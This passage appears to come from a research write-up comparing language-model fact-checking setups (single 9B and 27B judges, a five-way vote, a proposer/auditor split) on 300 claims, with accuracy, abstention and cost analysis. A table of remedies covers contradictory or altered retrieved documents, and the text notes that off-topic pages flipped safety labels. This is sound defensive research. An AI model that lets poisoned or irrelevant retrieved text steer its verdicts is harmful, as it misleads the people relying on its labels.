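- **Divided roles.** Two calls to a model propose quotations for and against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor, which doesn't know which side proposed a quotation, decides what it establishes. The program then works out the verdict, or abstains if no quotation has survived.

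The table separates decisions ("supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence") from correct answers of "not enough information". The number of wrong decisions is the total number of decisions minus the number that were right.

| System | Correct out of 300 | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 153 | 50 | 3,754 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 118 | 28 | 3,824 |
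| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 163 | 49 | 18,678 |
| Divided roles, 9B | 164 | 130 | 36 | 17,244 |

The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge because it abstained on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. When it did decide, it was right slightly more often. For example, one claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't include the men's names. The 9B judge answered "supported", which matched the annotators, and the 27B judge answered "not enough information".

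That reading is arguably more careful, since the prompt called for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model and turned off built-in reasoning for all the models. A prompt written for the larger model might remove the gap, so the result is a reason not to assume that a larger judge is better, but it doesn't show that a larger judge is usually worse.

The vote scored 3.3 points higher than the single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.7. It corrected 17 of the single judge's verdicts and got 7 wrong that the single judge had right, so 8% of verdicts changed between right and wrong. Individual readings varied more, with all five agreeing on only 200 claims and at least one differing on the remaining third, though little had changed except the order of the passages. Some of these differences may not be due to order, because the same team had seen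 verdicts change between runs with identical input.

The benefit of voting may depend on the evidence. In an earlier test with retrieved web pages, a vote over eight readings got 48 of 100 claims right and a single reading got 50. Voting can reduce errors that depend on the order of the evidence, but it can't correct an error that the model makes in every order.

Using different models doesn't guarantee different errors either. Of the 124 claims that both the 27B Qwen judge and a 31B Gemma judge got wrong, the two gave the same wrong verdict on 115. When the roles were divided, the result depended mainly on which model was the auditor, and using an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts more independent.

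Divided roles worked better as a second opinion. If they produced a verdict, it replaced the 9B judge's; otherwise the judge's verdict stood. This combination got 195 claims right, almost the same as the vote, and used about 21,000 tokens per claim. It corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts and overturned 7 correct ones. Unlike a vote, it also leaves a record of quotations that a person can check.

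The quotations are sometimes irrelevant to the claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the real evidence, the 9B judge still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27B judge on 21. The system with divided roles gave verdicts on 38 with a 9B auditor and 25 with a 27B auditor. One of the claims was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposers quoted a passage, written for an unrelated claim, that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The passage had only the number 365 in common with the claim, but the proposers presented it as a refutation, the 9B auditor accepted it, and the system answered "refuted".

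### Matching remedies to failures

Each remedy depends on something that has to go right:

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GLAD | Contradictory sentences in the training evidence | Most retrieved sentences being sound |
| ReliabilityRAG | A minority of contradictory documents | A sound majority that agrees |
| MIRAGE | Documents that conflict too much to trust | Visible conflict, and a good memory to fall back on |
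| Discriminator | Altered documents like those in its training data | Alterations that leave traces |
| Intent-guided decoding | Documents that contradict a known fact | The right answer being in memory |
| Vote of five | Verdicts that vary with passage order | Most readings being right |

Nearly all of these remedies are poorly suited to under-specified queries. For "noun university", the retrieved pages may contain consistent information about grammar, and the model's memory may not be enough to determine what the user wants. Only better retrieval or a clarifying question addresses that failure directly. The discriminator and the decoding method also offer no special protection against accurate but off-topic pages. In tests by She and colleagues, such pages flipped safety labels, and the remedies they tried, prompt warnings and more reasoning, had small or mixed effects.

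Distillation prevents the Student model from seeing misleading pages when it is used, but the contamination results suggest that bad evidence can still do lasting harm through training.

Rules that force a classifier to abstain can be too broad. They lowered accuracy in the claim checker from the error analyses, and a similar rule prevented a correct answer here. The claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, but three passages put the share at about 8% to 11%. The three judges that the researchers quote all answered "refuted". With divided roles, every version abstained because the program accepted numerical comparisons only if the claim stated a time period.

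What an abstention costs depends on how bad a wrong decision is. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and an abstention is worth nothing. The value of each system on the 300 claims is then

9B judge: 153 − 50c

27B judge: 118 − 28c

vote of five: 163 − 49c

The 27B judge is better than the 9B judge when c, the penalty for an error, is above 35/22 (about 1.6), even though it got 30 fewer claims right on the usual count. The vote beats the 9B judge at any value of c and is the best of the three until c reaches about 2.1. Above that, the cautious 27B judge is best, and above about 4.2, giving no verdicts would be better. These thresholds apply to this mix of claims and leave out the cost of computation and of people to handle abstentions. A fact-checking organisation may have such people, but a search engine that labels millions of queries has to choose a label or treat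 the query as unclassified.
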